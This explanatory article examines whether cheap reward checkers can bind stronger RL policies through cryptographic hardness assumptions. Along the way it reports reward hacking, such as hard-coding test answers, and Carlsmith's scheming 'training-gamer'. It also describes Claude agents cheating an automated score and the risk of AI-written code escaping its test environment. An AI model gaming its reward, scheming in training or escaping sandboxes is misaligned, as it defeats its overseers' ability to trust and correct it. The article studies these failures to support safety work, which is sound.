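# Hardness assumptions and weak reward checkers: when a cheap check can bind a far stronger policy

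## Reward checkers, policies and hardness assumptions

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and reward. The system attempts a task, a reward checker scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers call the system being trained the policy because, mathematically, it is a rule that turns inputs (a question, a codebase, the position in a game) into answers or actions. The reward checker may be a program, a second AI model or a person, and it is often much weaker than the policy. For example, a short script that runs a handful of tests may score a language model that can write thousands of lines of code.

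Since the 1970s, cryptographers have designed checks that work against adversaries with far more computing power than the checker. The chip in a payment terminal can reject a forged digital signature even if the forger owns a data centre, provided that forging one requires solving a mathematical problem that no method can solve quickly. Nobody has proved that fast methods are impossible, so cryptographers rely on hardness assumptions, which are unproved beliefs that no algorithm within a stated limit on computation solves a given problem. The hope is that a weak reward checker could rely on similar assumptions.

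### Reward hacking

Suppose a developer wants a policy to write a function that sorts lists of numbers. The checker runs the function on twenty lists and gives one point for each output that matches the expected answer. If the policy can read the test file, it can instead write a function that recognises those twenty lists and returns the stored answers. This function scores twenty points but fails on any other list. If one of the expected answers is wrong, it even outscores a correct sorting routine, which gets only nineteen.

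Reward hacking means getting high reward by exploiting the checker instead of doing the intended task. It can begin without planning. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which some models found an exploit by chance, received reward for it and then used it more and more. Training may also encourage habits that make such accidents more likely. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* points out that reinforcement learning favours persistence, long-shot attempts and perhaps even reasoning about how the grading works, all of which also help models complete tasks honestly.

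Faulty tests are only one source of the problem. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model, a second AI system that rates the output. An agent that cares only about passing the correct tests gets less reward than it could, because reward also comes from passing the erroneous tests and from output that the reward model happens to rate highly. The paper also predicts that the problem will get worse as companies train on harder tasks.

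### The reward tie

The literature on scheming explains why the difference between nineteen points and twenty matters. A scheming model performs well in training in order to gain power later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) classifies models by what they aim at. A "training-gamer" understands how its training works and aims at the reward itself, while a "training saint" aims at the thing the process rewards. Carlsmith compares the first to an engineer who works for a good performance review and the second to one who just tries to make good widgets.

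If the checker gives more reward for something other than the intended work, the training-gamer gets the extra reward and a model that does the work as intended does not, so training pushes towards gaming. If nothing the model can do gets more reward than the intended work, the training-gamer's best plan is to do that work. The two models then behave alike and get the same reward, so training gives gaming no advantage.

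That second situation needs a name and a careful definition. A training environment is ungameable, relative to a given policy, if no strategy within the policy's reach earns more than doing the task as intended. The words "within reach" carry most of the weight. Cryptographers speak of a bounded adversary, an attacker limited to a stated amount of computation, number of attempts or stock of knowledge, and the policy plays that part here. Write B for its budget and R(s) for the expected reward of a strategy s. The gaming gap is then

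G(B) = (highest R(s) among all strategies within B) − (highest R(s) among intended strategies within B).

The gap is never negative, because the intended strategies are a subset of all strategies. The environment is ungameable relative to B when the gap is zero. In the sorting example, the gap is one point for a competent policy that can read the test file and zero for a policy that cannot read or guess the tests.

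A policy with a bigger budget can reach more exploits, but it can also do more of the task honestly. A policy too weak to write a sorting routine may still manage to copy answers out of a file, and for that policy the gap is nearly the whole twenty points. Once it learns to sort, the gap shrinks to the one point that the faulty test is worth. A checker often stays the same while the policy improves, so an environment that was ungameable at first may not stay that way. Which exploits a policy finds also depends on what it happens to try. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that many current models probably finish training without certain hacks that would have increased their reward, because they never explored them.

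A small gap may matter more when training has little "slack", Carlsmith's term for the room training leaves for behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward. A low-slack process resembles a ruthless financial firm that fires anyone who falls behind on profits, so a small advantage for gaming may determine what kind of model training produces. With more slack, a model can give up a little reward and still survive training.

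A tie in reward is also only limited reassurance, because other features of the training process then decide between the two kinds of model, and Carlsmith finds considerations on both sides. Very many long-term goals would give a model a reason to scheme, while few would make it do the task for its own sake, so picking a goal at random would favour schemers. On the other side, scheming takes extra reasoning. In a toy calculation, Carlsmith supposes that a model can take at most 10,000 reasoning steps in sequence and uses ten of them to decide to play along with its training. That is about 0.1% of its computation, which Carlsmith guesses outweighs the saving from having a simpler goal, though he admits that the numbers are rough. An ungameable environment removes one push in the wrong direction, but it cannot show that a model's motives are good. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection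 model* stresses that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes once the model is in use.

### Problems that are easy to check and hard to solve

Claiming that a policy cannot find an exploit requires a theory of what limited computation can and cannot do. Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the required computation grows with the length of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers can be confirmed in polynomial time using extra data called a certificate. Formally, a problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checker V such that the answer for input x is yes exactly when V(x, w) accepts for some certificate w of length at most polynomial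 in the length of x.

*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates the idea with Sudoku. Filling in the grid can be painstaking, but checking a completed one takes seconds. The completed grid is the certificate that the puzzle has a solution. If a puzzle has no solution, the definition of NP does not guarantee a short proof of that.

Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, but *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) described the question in late November 2026 as unsettled since 1971.

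Factoring shows the asymmetry between finding an answer and checking it. Checking a proposed pair of factors takes one multiplication. For 101 × 113 = 11,413, that means nine single-digit products by hand. Finding a factor of 11,413 by trying the primes in order takes twenty-six attempts. With two six-digit primes, the multiplication takes 36 single-digit products, while the search may have to run through as many as 78,498 primes. Each further digit in the primes adds a little to the multiplication but makes the search nearly ten times longer. Mathematicians have much better methods than trying every prime, but the best published ones for ordinary computers still have running times that grow faster than any polynomial in the number of digits. A large quantum computer would factor such numbers quickly, though.

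RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on the assumption that factoring is slow. Tangermann (2026) reported in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* that, as of 3 December 2026, no AI company had publicly announced a way to break RSA. But Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that AI companies had by then told the US government of discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use.

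A problem is worst-case hard if every fast algorithm fails on at least some inputs. It is average-case hard if every fast algorithm fails on a substantial share of inputs drawn at random from a stated source. The source matters in factoring, for example. Half of all whole numbers are even, so a number picked at random has 2 as a factor half the time, while the product of two random primes of equal length has no such easy factor. Cryptography needs average-case hardness because a scheme that is hard to break in only a few cases is not secure.

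It also needs a one-way function, which is a function f that is quick to compute but hard to undo on random inputs. More exactly, for a random input x of length n, any polynomial-time algorithm given f(x) has only a negligible chance of finding an input that f maps to the same output. "Negligible" means that the chance shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of n. Multiplying two random primes of equal length is the standard candidate.

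### Why P ≠ NP would not be enough

A proof that P and NP differ would not be enough to show that secure cryptography is possible. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, illustrates this with five possible worlds, each consistent with what mathematicians could then prove. In each world, a schoolteacher, Professor Grouse, wants to humiliate the young Carl Friedrich Gauss with a problem the boy cannot solve. Grouse is less capable than Gauss, but must be able to show the class the answer afterwards.

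In Algorithmica, P equals NP, or near enough. Grouse has no hope there, because any method of recognising a right answer can be turned into a method of finding one. *The Five Worlds of Impagliazzo* (Kabanets and Andrews, 2011) explains that one-way functions cannot exist in this world, because inverting f only means finding an x for which f(x) equals the given output, and that is a search whose answers are easy to check.

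In Heuristica, hard problems exist, but they are rare, and finding one is itself hard. Impagliazzo imagines Grouse taking a week to find a problem that would occupy Gauss for a day, and a year to find one that would occupy him for a month. P ≠ NP is true in this world, but it doesn't help the weaker party, because finding a hard problem takes the defender at least as much effort as solving it takes the attacker. Impagliazzo's rule of thumb is to assume that whoever wants to break a system will devote far more resources to it than its ordinary users devote to running it, which suits reward checkers too.

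In Pessiland, which Impagliazzo considers the worst of his five worlds, hard problems are plentiful but one-way functions do not exist. Grouse can give Gauss problems that Gauss cannot solve, but Grouse cannot solve them either. Suppose Grouse had a recipe that turned random coin flips into a hard problem together with its solution. The step from coin flips to problem is a function, and without one-way functions Gauss can invert it to recover the flips, then use them to compute the solution.

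Only the last two worlds have cryptography in the usual sense. Minicrypt has one-way functions, which are enough for secret-key encryption and digital signatures. Cryptomania adds public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate privately without first sharing a secret. A proof of P ≠ NP would essentially rule out Algorithmica but none of the other four worlds. Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* describes a possible way to rule out Pessiland. The cryptographers Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass found a natural problem that is hard on average exactly when one-way functions exist. The problem is roughly to find the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. Pessiland would be ruled out if someone showed that every NP problem is easy on average whenever this one is.

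### Provers and verifiers

Cryptographers describe a check as an exchange between a prover, the strong party that makes a claim, and a verifier, the weak party that checks it. A check is complete if the verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover. Its soundness error is the best chance any prover has of getting a false claim accepted. If one round of checking has a soundness error of one half, twenty independent rounds bring it below one in a million.

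Soundness can be statistical or computational. Statistical soundness is stronger because it holds against every prover, however powerful. A Sudoku checker has it, since any grid that passes is a solution no matter how the prover found it. Such a checker would be safe even in Algorithmica. Computational soundness holds only against provers that cannot solve some hard problem. For example, a checker might compare a 256-bit fingerprint of a long file instead of the file itself. Wrong files with the right fingerprint exist, so the check is sound only as long as nobody can find one.

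A reduction is a proof that any successful attack on a system could be turned into a solution to the hard problem the system is based on. For example, if breaking the system would yield a way to factor, and factoring is hard, then breaking the system is hard too.

In training, the policy is the prover, the reward checker is the verifier, and the claim is that the output does the task as intended. Suppose the checker gives a reward of 1 for every output it accepts and 0 otherwise, and always accepts genuine solutions. A policy that can solve a fraction q of its tasks and submits only genuine solutions gets an average reward of q. If it also submits false solutions to the remaining tasks, and the checker accepts each with probability s (the soundness error), its average reward rises to q + (1 − q)s. The gaming gap is the difference, (1 − q)s. With q at 0.6 and s at 5%, the gap is 0.02, which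 training may well pick up. With s at one in a million, the gap is less than a millionth. Most checkers cannot reduce the gap to zero, so the practical aim is to make it too small for training to act on.

People disagree about when a weak reward checker can bind a much stronger policy in this way. Optimists start from the common experience that reviewing work is easier than doing it, and hope that certificates or a well-designed interrogation of the policy will make most tasks worth training on easy to check. Sceptics reply that this experience comes from tasks people chose because they were easy to check, and that nobody can specify what would count as a false claim in response to an open-ended request, such as one for a promising research plan. People also disagree about whether a bug so obscure that the policy will almost certainly never stumble on it counts as protection or is just a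 flaw. Even with a real hardness assumption behind the checker, the computation needed to fool it must exceed the policy's computing budget by a wide enough margin, and AI systems have begun to find weaknesses in cryptography themselves.

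## The dispute over whether checking is easier than producing

Much of the argument about weak reward checkers depends on the claim that judging finished work is easier than producing it. If the claim holds widely enough, a person or a small model can supervise a policy that is better at the task than they are. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have argued about the claim online since at least 2022, partly over what "easier" means.

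### The optimists' case

Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) responds to a pessimistic essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano read Yudkowsky as arguing that people could not verify the most valuable work an advanced AI might offer, such as a contribution to alignment research. He thought this was probably wrong and clearly overconfident because, he argued, verification is much easier than generation in virtually every field of research and development.

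In the same essay, Christiano doubts that any reward function we could build would stay safe if an arbitrarily smart AI optimised it as hard as possible. He has more hope for a reward function that gets smarter alongside the policy, so his optimism offers little support for writing one checker and leaving it unchanged throughout training.

Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, based a research plan on the claim that checking is easier than producing. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he proposes training an AI to do alignment research while people concentrate on judging the results. AI assistants would help them judge, and those judgments would be used to train more capable systems, which could then help judge harder work. Leike calls this recursive reward modelling and says it works only as long as evaluation stays easier than generation.

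Leike collects evidence from many fields that checking is easier than producing, starting with the common belief that P and NP differ. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build, and employers judge their staff in far less time than the staff spend working. His most detailed example is NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that tested its reviewing by having separate committees judge the same papers. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. Yet the committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94% of the time on accepting the papers rated highly enough for a talk.

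The 77% agreement rate is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time. Committees may also agree because both missed the same flaw. Still, Leike has a good answer to the claim that alignment research is no easier to evaluate than to produce. If that were true, a human who solved the alignment problem could not convince anyone else, and the field would be in trouble with or without AI.

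Leike also lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether scrambled data is an encrypted version of one. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot tell what is in them without laboratory equipment, and low-quality products often flood that market.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei predicts that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI on it. He calls this the "verifier's law". Five properties make a task suitable for training: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Wei's example of a task with all five is finding the smallest hexagon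 that holds eleven hexagons of side one. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates and tests candidate solutions, worked on this problem.

Wei thinks that checking is sometimes as hard as producing, or harder. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking someone else's sum, and a person can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years. Preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, marking a competition problem is trivial, and with a good set of tests, the reader doesn't have to work through a program line by line.

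Verifier's law predicts that training will raise a score that is quick and easy to compute, but the work may not improve equally. The sorting test with one wrong answer meets Wei's conditions for the programs people normally write, yet a policy that can read the test file still earns the extra point. Wei's fourth property, the close link between verdict and quality, has to hold throughout training, and training itself can weaken that link.

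### Three meanings of "easier"

Checking might be easier than producing because it takes less computation or time. It might take less skill, so someone who could not do the work can still judge it. Or it might stay accurate against an adversarial producer that searches for wrong outputs the checker would accept.

A check can be easy to write, quick to run or hard to fool without being all three. Suppose a contractor supplies a function that takes a 64-bit number and must never return zero. A three-line script that tries every input takes almost no skill to write and no contractor can fool it, but at a billion inputs a second it would run for about 585 years. A script that tries a thousand random inputs is just as easy to write and finishes at once, but it will almost certainly pass a function that returns zero on a single secret input. An expert might find that input by reading the code,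 which is quick and may defeat the contractor, but then the checker needs at least as much skill as the producer.

Leike's spectators are evidence that checking can take less skill than producing, since most of them cannot play. They would judge less reliably if the players could alter the scoreboard. Because NeurIPS reviewers are researchers who also write such papers, the figures on their reviewing are evidence about time rather than skill. Checking does not always take less skill. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that on tasks such as recalling facts, verifying an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that models judge the steps of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems correctly more often than they write correct steps, though guessing alone gets some verdicts right.

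P ≠ NP is a conjecture about how hard it is to compute solutions. Checkers for NP problems also protect against adversaries, but that protection comes from their statistical soundness and would remain if P equaled NP.

A reward checker needs this protection more than it needs to use few resources. Reinforcement learning also strengthens behaviour that the checker scores highly by mistake, so it can put adversarial pressure on the checker even when the policy has no intention to deceive. *Can we safely automate alignment research* makes a similar distinction between evaluating AIs that are actively adversarial and evaluating those that are not.

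### Whether evaluators must reject every bad proposal

Leike separated a weak claim from a strong one in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier 2022 post about his plan. The weak claim is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating alignment proposals than at generating them. The strong claim is that evaluators can tell all the good proposals from the bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. Leike thought that if the strong claim were true, training on human ratings should in principle be enough to align the first automated researcher. He was fairly optimistic about the weak claim but thought the strong one was probably false, though he was not certain it would be false for the first systems able to do useful alignment research.

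Leike cares more about accepted bad proposals than about rejected good ones, because a developer can make up for lost good proposals by using more compute. Suppose an AI produces 10,000 proposals, of which 100 are good. An evaluator who accepts every good proposal and 5% of the bad ones will pass 100 good and 495 bad, so 83% of the accepted proposals are bad. A stricter evaluator who rejects half the good proposals but accepts only one in 10,000 bad ones will pass 50 good and about one bad. Either evaluator's checking might take a hundredth of the effort that went into the proposals, so the weak claim could be true of both.

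In prover-verifier terms, the strong claim requires a soundness error at or very near zero. The weak claim sets no limit on that error, but it may be enough for a developer who wants better output on average. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that judging is easier than generating in creative work too, because a writer has to search for something both good and new. It also notes that selecting with an approximate judge raises expected quality but doesn't guarantee a correct output.

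Alignment researcher John Wentworth, a persistent critic of Christiano's claim, objected in the same discussion that rewarding research for looking promising to a human reviewer also rewards research that fools the reviewer. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. Christiano replied that the size of the problem depends on the field. He said that recognising good work is much easier than producing it in mathematics, and that the gap is also large in physics and computer science, even where nobody has stated a formal theorem. He placed alignment somewhere in the middle.

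Wentworth explained the difference by arguing that evaluation is easy in those fields because researchers have found robust mathematical formulations of what they study, while alignment has none yet. Christiano answered that good formulations are much easier to recognise than to invent. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, doubted this even for ciphers. He guessed that designing the standard cipher AES took perhaps a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning to recognise a good cipher.

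Another participant tried to settle the matter by counting. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ texts of a certain length are alignment proposals that look promising to a reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct. A promising proposal picked at random then has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of being correct, and choosing the most promising-looking ones does not help. Christiano objected that the same count applies to proposals by humans, some of which are good, so it leaves out whatever makes those proposals good. He expected that fooling a short evaluation would be easier than doing good work, but that good work would quickly become the easier of the two as evaluations got longer and included well-informed critics. If he is right, much depends on how much evaluation a developer can do, especially in training, where a policy may produce millions of outputs.

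### Programs that halt

Wentworth set out his objection more formally in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy to verify. People who have spent time on P versus NP tend to feel that verification is easier than generation, and P ≠ NP does mean roughly that, but only for problems where verification is easy. Wentworth calls this narrower claim much less impressive.

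He then gives a task where checking is harder than producing. Writing a program that halts, or eventually stops, is trivial, but deciding whether a given program halts is impossible in general. If a checker H were always right, one could write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then loops forever if H returns "halts" and stops if H returns "loops". Either answer would be wrong, so no such checker can exist.

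The example compares writing one program with judging every program. A checker can still recognise that a particular program halts, especially a simple one. An issue of the newsletter Computer Things explains that any program that halts has a certificate. The producer states the number of steps N, and the checker runs the program for N steps to see whether it has stopped. This check is not quick in general, because N can be arbitrarily large.

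Several commenters on Wentworth's post replied that in complexity theory the verifier gets a certificate, or proof, along with the answer, and that the halting example leaves this out. One suggested semiprimes, the products of two primes, as a better example. Making a semiprime takes a single multiplication, but recognising one means factoring it, unless the two factors are supplied with it.

If the checker may ask for any kind of proof, checking a yes answer can never take more computation than finding one, for the same reason that P lies inside NP. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato similarly show in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification* that finding true statements about how a program behaves is harder, in terms of what is computable at all, than checking statements someone else supplies.

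For checkers that must judge any output they receive without help, such as a reward checker that scores the output alone, Wentworth's halting example refutes the claim that checking is easier than producing. But a developer can often require more from the policy, and the example is much weaker against a checker that rewards work only if it comes with a proof the checker can follow.

### Asking again

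Christiano's first reply on the same page began with everyday examples: reviewing papers is easier than writing them, people often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and a user can tell that software is useful without being able to write it. He then compared the halting example to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If someone delivers a pile of 6.0000001 inches, checking it requires very precise instruments and a philosophical judgment about what "tall" means, but the requester can skip that check and ask for a taller pile. Likewise, someone who asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic can say "try again".

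Wentworth thought borderline cases were a symptom of a more general problem, which is that verification gets hard when there is an adversary, even an implicit one, because the checker then has to work on every possible input. Asking again helps only if the buyer notices something doubtful, and an adversary looks for outputs the buyer won't doubt. He argued that Christiano's examples seem easy because nobody expects perfection. If reviewers faced a death sentence for missing an error in a paper, almost nobody would feel competent to review one. He also argued that catching fraud is easier than committing it only if the checker is allowed to miss most of it, and that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure.

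Christiano answered that nobody would write papers under those rules either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. But that chance deters a policy only if training gives a lower reward for a detected false solution than for an unsolved problem. A human fraudster who is caught half the time may go to prison, whereas a policy that gets zero in both cases loses nothing by submitting a false solution.

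He also argued, more constructively, that AI systems can find flaws in secure software, which he thought was hard to check because an attacker can hide one flaw anywhere and the defender has to search everywhere. Once a flaw is found, confirming it is usually easy. Leike relies on the same point in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, which describes a second model that points out possible bugs in a large codebase so that a person only has to judge whether each one is real.

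Christiano asked for a counterexample, meaning a vulnerability that is hard to recognise even after someone explains it. He had looked at winning entries from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such counterexamples even if they were common. He also suggested that unreliable juries show how often ordinary people cannot tell whether one lawyer has exposed a real flaw in the other's case. Christiano thought people could settle the question in software, because someone who claims a vulnerability can demonstrate it by attacking the system.

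This is good evidence that a person can confirm an attack without the skill to find it, since a working attack proves that the flaw exists. But as another commenter noticed, there is no matching proof that code has no flaws. A developer who fixes each bug an AI reports ends up with better code but still can't be sure that it is safe. Christiano's argument shifts the burden of finding flaws from the person to the critic, so it protects a reward checker only if the critic finds most of the flaws that the policy can exploit and reports them.

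### Refrigerators and outsourced code

Two years later, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth named this as the main source of his disagreements with Christiano about AI. He imagined picking a random object in his house, such as a keyboard or a refrigerator, and researching it thoroughly. He expected that he would usually find a flaw he had not noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers overlook. Wentworth expected alignment work by AI to have similar unnoticed flaws, because the people delegating it do not know what to look for. He thought Christiano was almost certainly wrong about verification, but he still saw a real chance that handing most alignment work to AI would succeed.

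Christiano claimed that checking is easier than producing, which can be true even though a hidden flaw in a refrigerator is hard to find. Most people would find it far harder to build a better refrigerator than to research the one they have. One commenter had the opposite experience to Wentworth's. When he researched popular products, he mostly found clever features he had not known about.

A long comment on the same page connects the refrigerator example to complexity theory. Suppose a shopper wants the refrigerator that is best by their own long-term values. To put that problem in NP, someone would have to write a test that a refrigerator can pass exactly when it is the best one. Nobody knows how to write that test, even with a perfect physical simulation of the shopper, because people's stated values and choices can both differ from their long-term values. A formal proof from an AI would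 not help either, because the shopper could not tell whether the proof's assumptions about their values were correct.

The best reply is that the argument uses "problem" in two different senses. In complexity theory, a problem is a precisely stated question. Counting all the ways to make a logical formula true is probably outside NP, but it can be done slowly by trying every combination. Nobody can describe any method, fast or slow, for finding the refrigerator that best fits the shopper's values. If somebody wrote down a quick way to score refrigerators by those values, the problem would be in P, since a computer could score every model on sale and pick the highest. The refrigerator problem is outside NP because nobody has stated it precisely, and more compute would not change that.

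All three meanings of "easier" assume that the checker has a right verdict to reach, and the refrigerator example calls that into question. Hardness assumptions don't help here, because they can only stop a policy from passing a test that somebody has managed to write. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point mathematically. If an answer's correctness depends on something the evaluator has left unstated, no deterministic verifier can be right every time. For example, two shoppers may type the same request, but one of them has a very small kitchen. A verifier that receives only the request has to give both shoppers the same verdict on the same refrigerator, so it will sometimes be wrong for one of them.

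The refrigerator comment also describes a developer who outsources part of an app, gets back a large chunk of C code, and wants to know whether it does what they want and whether it has security holes. The first question is much like the refrigerator case. Tools can prove that a program meets a formal specification, but writing the specification can take as much work as writing the program, and the developer may not know precisely what they want. The second question is easier to state, but the answer has to hold for every input an attacker might send. Proving the absence of security holes can take exhaustive formal verification or a full audit even when the code was simple to write, as *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) also observes. Wei's example of a website that takes engineers years to build and a layperson minutes to check holds for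 whether the pages load and the buttons work, but the layperson would learn nothing about the site's security that way.

Running a program, the obvious way to check it, may not be safe when an untrusted AI wrote it. Leike suggests that the code could contain a way to break out of its test environment, in which case reviewers would have to read it before running it. He concedes that rewriting the code from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

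Reviewing a program is hard partly because the programmer can stick to techniques they understand, while the reviewer has to deal with whatever the programmer chose. A buyer can reduce that disadvantage by limiting what they accept. A commenter on Wentworth's halting post notes that harmless HTML, the code behind web pages, is easy to write but hard to recognise, so most websites refuse HTML from their users and offer a simpler format. Somebody who needs a program that halts could accept only programs without loops or recursion, all of which halt. Such rules hold up against an adversary and take very little compute or skill to apply, but they also exclude many honest solutions, and for some tasks they would exclude all of them.

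### Leike's plan in practice

By 2026 AI systems were doing some of the research that Leike had wanted to delegate. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of the language model Claude looked for ways to train a strong model using only a much weaker model's labels. A method's score was the share of the performance gap it closed, with 0 meaning that the strong model did no better than its weak teacher and 1 meaning that it did as well as with correct labels. Two human researchers spent seven days on existing methods and reached 0.23. The Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

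The researchers had chosen a problem with a single objective score and kept the correct labels out of the agents' reach, but the agents still found ways to cheat. On mathematics problems, one found that the most common answer was usually correct and had the strong model pick it, skipping the weak teacher. On a coding task, an agent ran the programs it was supposed to judge to see which ones worked. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Wen, Qiu and colleagues add in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report on the experiment, that limiting each agent's submissions suppressed such tricks only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten over hundreds of hours. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, it gained half a point, which was within the noise.

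Both sides would have predicted roughly this result. Scoring the work took far less effort than producing it, and people could recognise a trick once they had seen it, as Christiano expected. The automatic score became unreliable when agents optimised it, as Wentworth expected, and human inspection was needed to catch them. Wen and colleagues, including Leike, conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting.

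Work without a clear score has gone less well. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, reports that his colleagues spent a good part of 2025 on hard, fuzzy tasks and made little progress. They don't know why, but their best guess is that the fuzzy tasks they have labels for don't benefit from reasoning. Leike still expects automation to succeed, because several areas of alignment research already have usable measures and researchers could write and refine scoring guides for others. In a later experiment, described in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic again gave Claude problems that public benchmarks could score.

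## What cryptographic security proofs have that reward checkers lack

The designer of a login system has to assume that some attackers are cleverer than she is and have far more computing power. She cannot list all their tricks in advance, but she can prove that any trick that works would also solve a problem that nobody is known to have solved. A reward checker needs similar protection, because training will produce outputs that its developer never thought of.

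### How a designer binds a cleverer attacker

A security proof begins with a game, which is a precise statement of what the attacker sees, what it may do and what counts as winning. In the usual game for digital signatures, the attacker sees the public key, asks for signatures on any messages it likes, and wins by producing a valid signature on a message it did not ask about. The game does not specify the attacker's method, so a proof covers methods nobody has invented yet.

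The defender also needs something the attacker does not know, or the attacker could copy whatever the defender does. This is often a secret key, and cryptographers assume that the attacker knows the rest of the design (Kerckhoffs's principle). Fresh randomness also works, for example when the defender picks a question at random after the attacker has fixed its answers. The defender can use a commitment scheme to hold the attacker to those answers without seeing them early. Dodis (2012), in *Lecture 14*, compares such a scheme to a locked box that hides its contents and opens in only one way.

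The defender must also sample the problem from a distribution that nearly always yields hard instances. An attacker who could choose which number to factor could multiply two known primes and submit them as the answer.

A reduction is an algorithm that uses any winning attacker as a component to solve the hard problem. It needs only the attacker's answers, so it works even if nobody understands how the attacker finds them.

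### A reduction worked through

A server has N accounts and uses a public one-way function f. For each account i, it draws a random password xᵢ, gives it to the user and keeps only yᵢ = f(xᵢ). When somebody tries to log in to account i, the server applies f to the password it receives and compares the result with yᵢ.

In the game, the attacker has stolen the file of stored values. It can also trick users into revealing their passwords, choosing each victim based on what it has learned so far. It wins if it names an account whose user it has not tricked and supplies any string that f maps to that account's stored value.

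Suppose an attacker A wins this game with probability ε. The following algorithm then inverts f. It receives y\*, the output of f on a random input it does not know, and must find a string that f maps to y\*.

1. Pick one account, k, at random.
2. Draw random passwords for all the other accounts and compute their stored values. Enter y\* as the stored value for account k.
3. Run A on this file. When A tricks a user other than k, give it that user's password. If A tries to trick user k, give up.
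4. If A breaks into account k, output the string that A supplied.

The made-up file looks exactly like a real one, because y\* comes from a random input just as the other values do. A cannot tell which account is k, so it behaves as it would against a real server unless it asks for k's password. Against a real server, A wins with probability ε, and the account it breaks into is k in one case out of N. In those cases A has not asked for k's password, so the algorithm has not stopped early. The algorithm therefore inverts f with probability at least ε/N, and it takes little longer than A does.

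With 1,000 accounts and an attacker that wins half the time, the algorithm succeeds once in 2,000 attempts. If f is one-way, the algorithm can have only a negligible chance of success, so no such attacker exists. Dividing by N weakens the security guarantee, and cryptographers who calculate exact margins (a practice called concrete security) have to account for that loss.

The proof fails if users choose their own passwords, because the defender no longer draws the instances. Many users would choose "123456", so the planted value y\* would no longer look like its neighbours, and an attacker could get in by trying common passwords. Inverting f on a random input would be as hard as before, but the attacker would not need to do it.

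### The same theorem for a reward

The matching theorem for training would be that any policy that earns high reward without doing the task solves some hard problem X. Suppose the checker draws a task x and the policy returns an output z. Let V(x, z) mean that the checker accepts z, and let T(x, z) mean that z does the task as intended. The theorem would then be that if a policy within budget B makes V true and T false with probability ε, some algorithm with a slightly larger budget solves X with probability not much below ε. If nobody can solve X within that larger budget, the checker almost never accepts a false solution, and the gaming gap is close to zero.

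Somebody has to be able to define T, or the theorem has no content, but the checker does not have to be able to compute it. If it could, it would use T as its test. Reward checkers must also meet a requirement that rarely arises in cryptography. A policy is supposed to earn its reward by doing the task, whereas someone who breaks into an account has no honest way in. X must therefore stay out of reach even for a policy capable of doing the task.

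Factoring comes closest to meeting all these conditions. The checker draws two random primes, multiplies them and rewards the policy for returning two whole numbers greater than one with that product. The game is exact, the primes are secret, the checker draws the instance, and the reduction is trivial because earning the reward means factoring the number. The checker would be sound without any hardness assumption, since every answer it accepts is correct. Hardness only ensures that the policy can't earn the reward with little computation. According to Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), the weaknesses that AI companies reported to the US government are in the underlying mathematics of the cryptography. If factoring turned out to be easy, the policy would earn more reward, but still only for correct answers.

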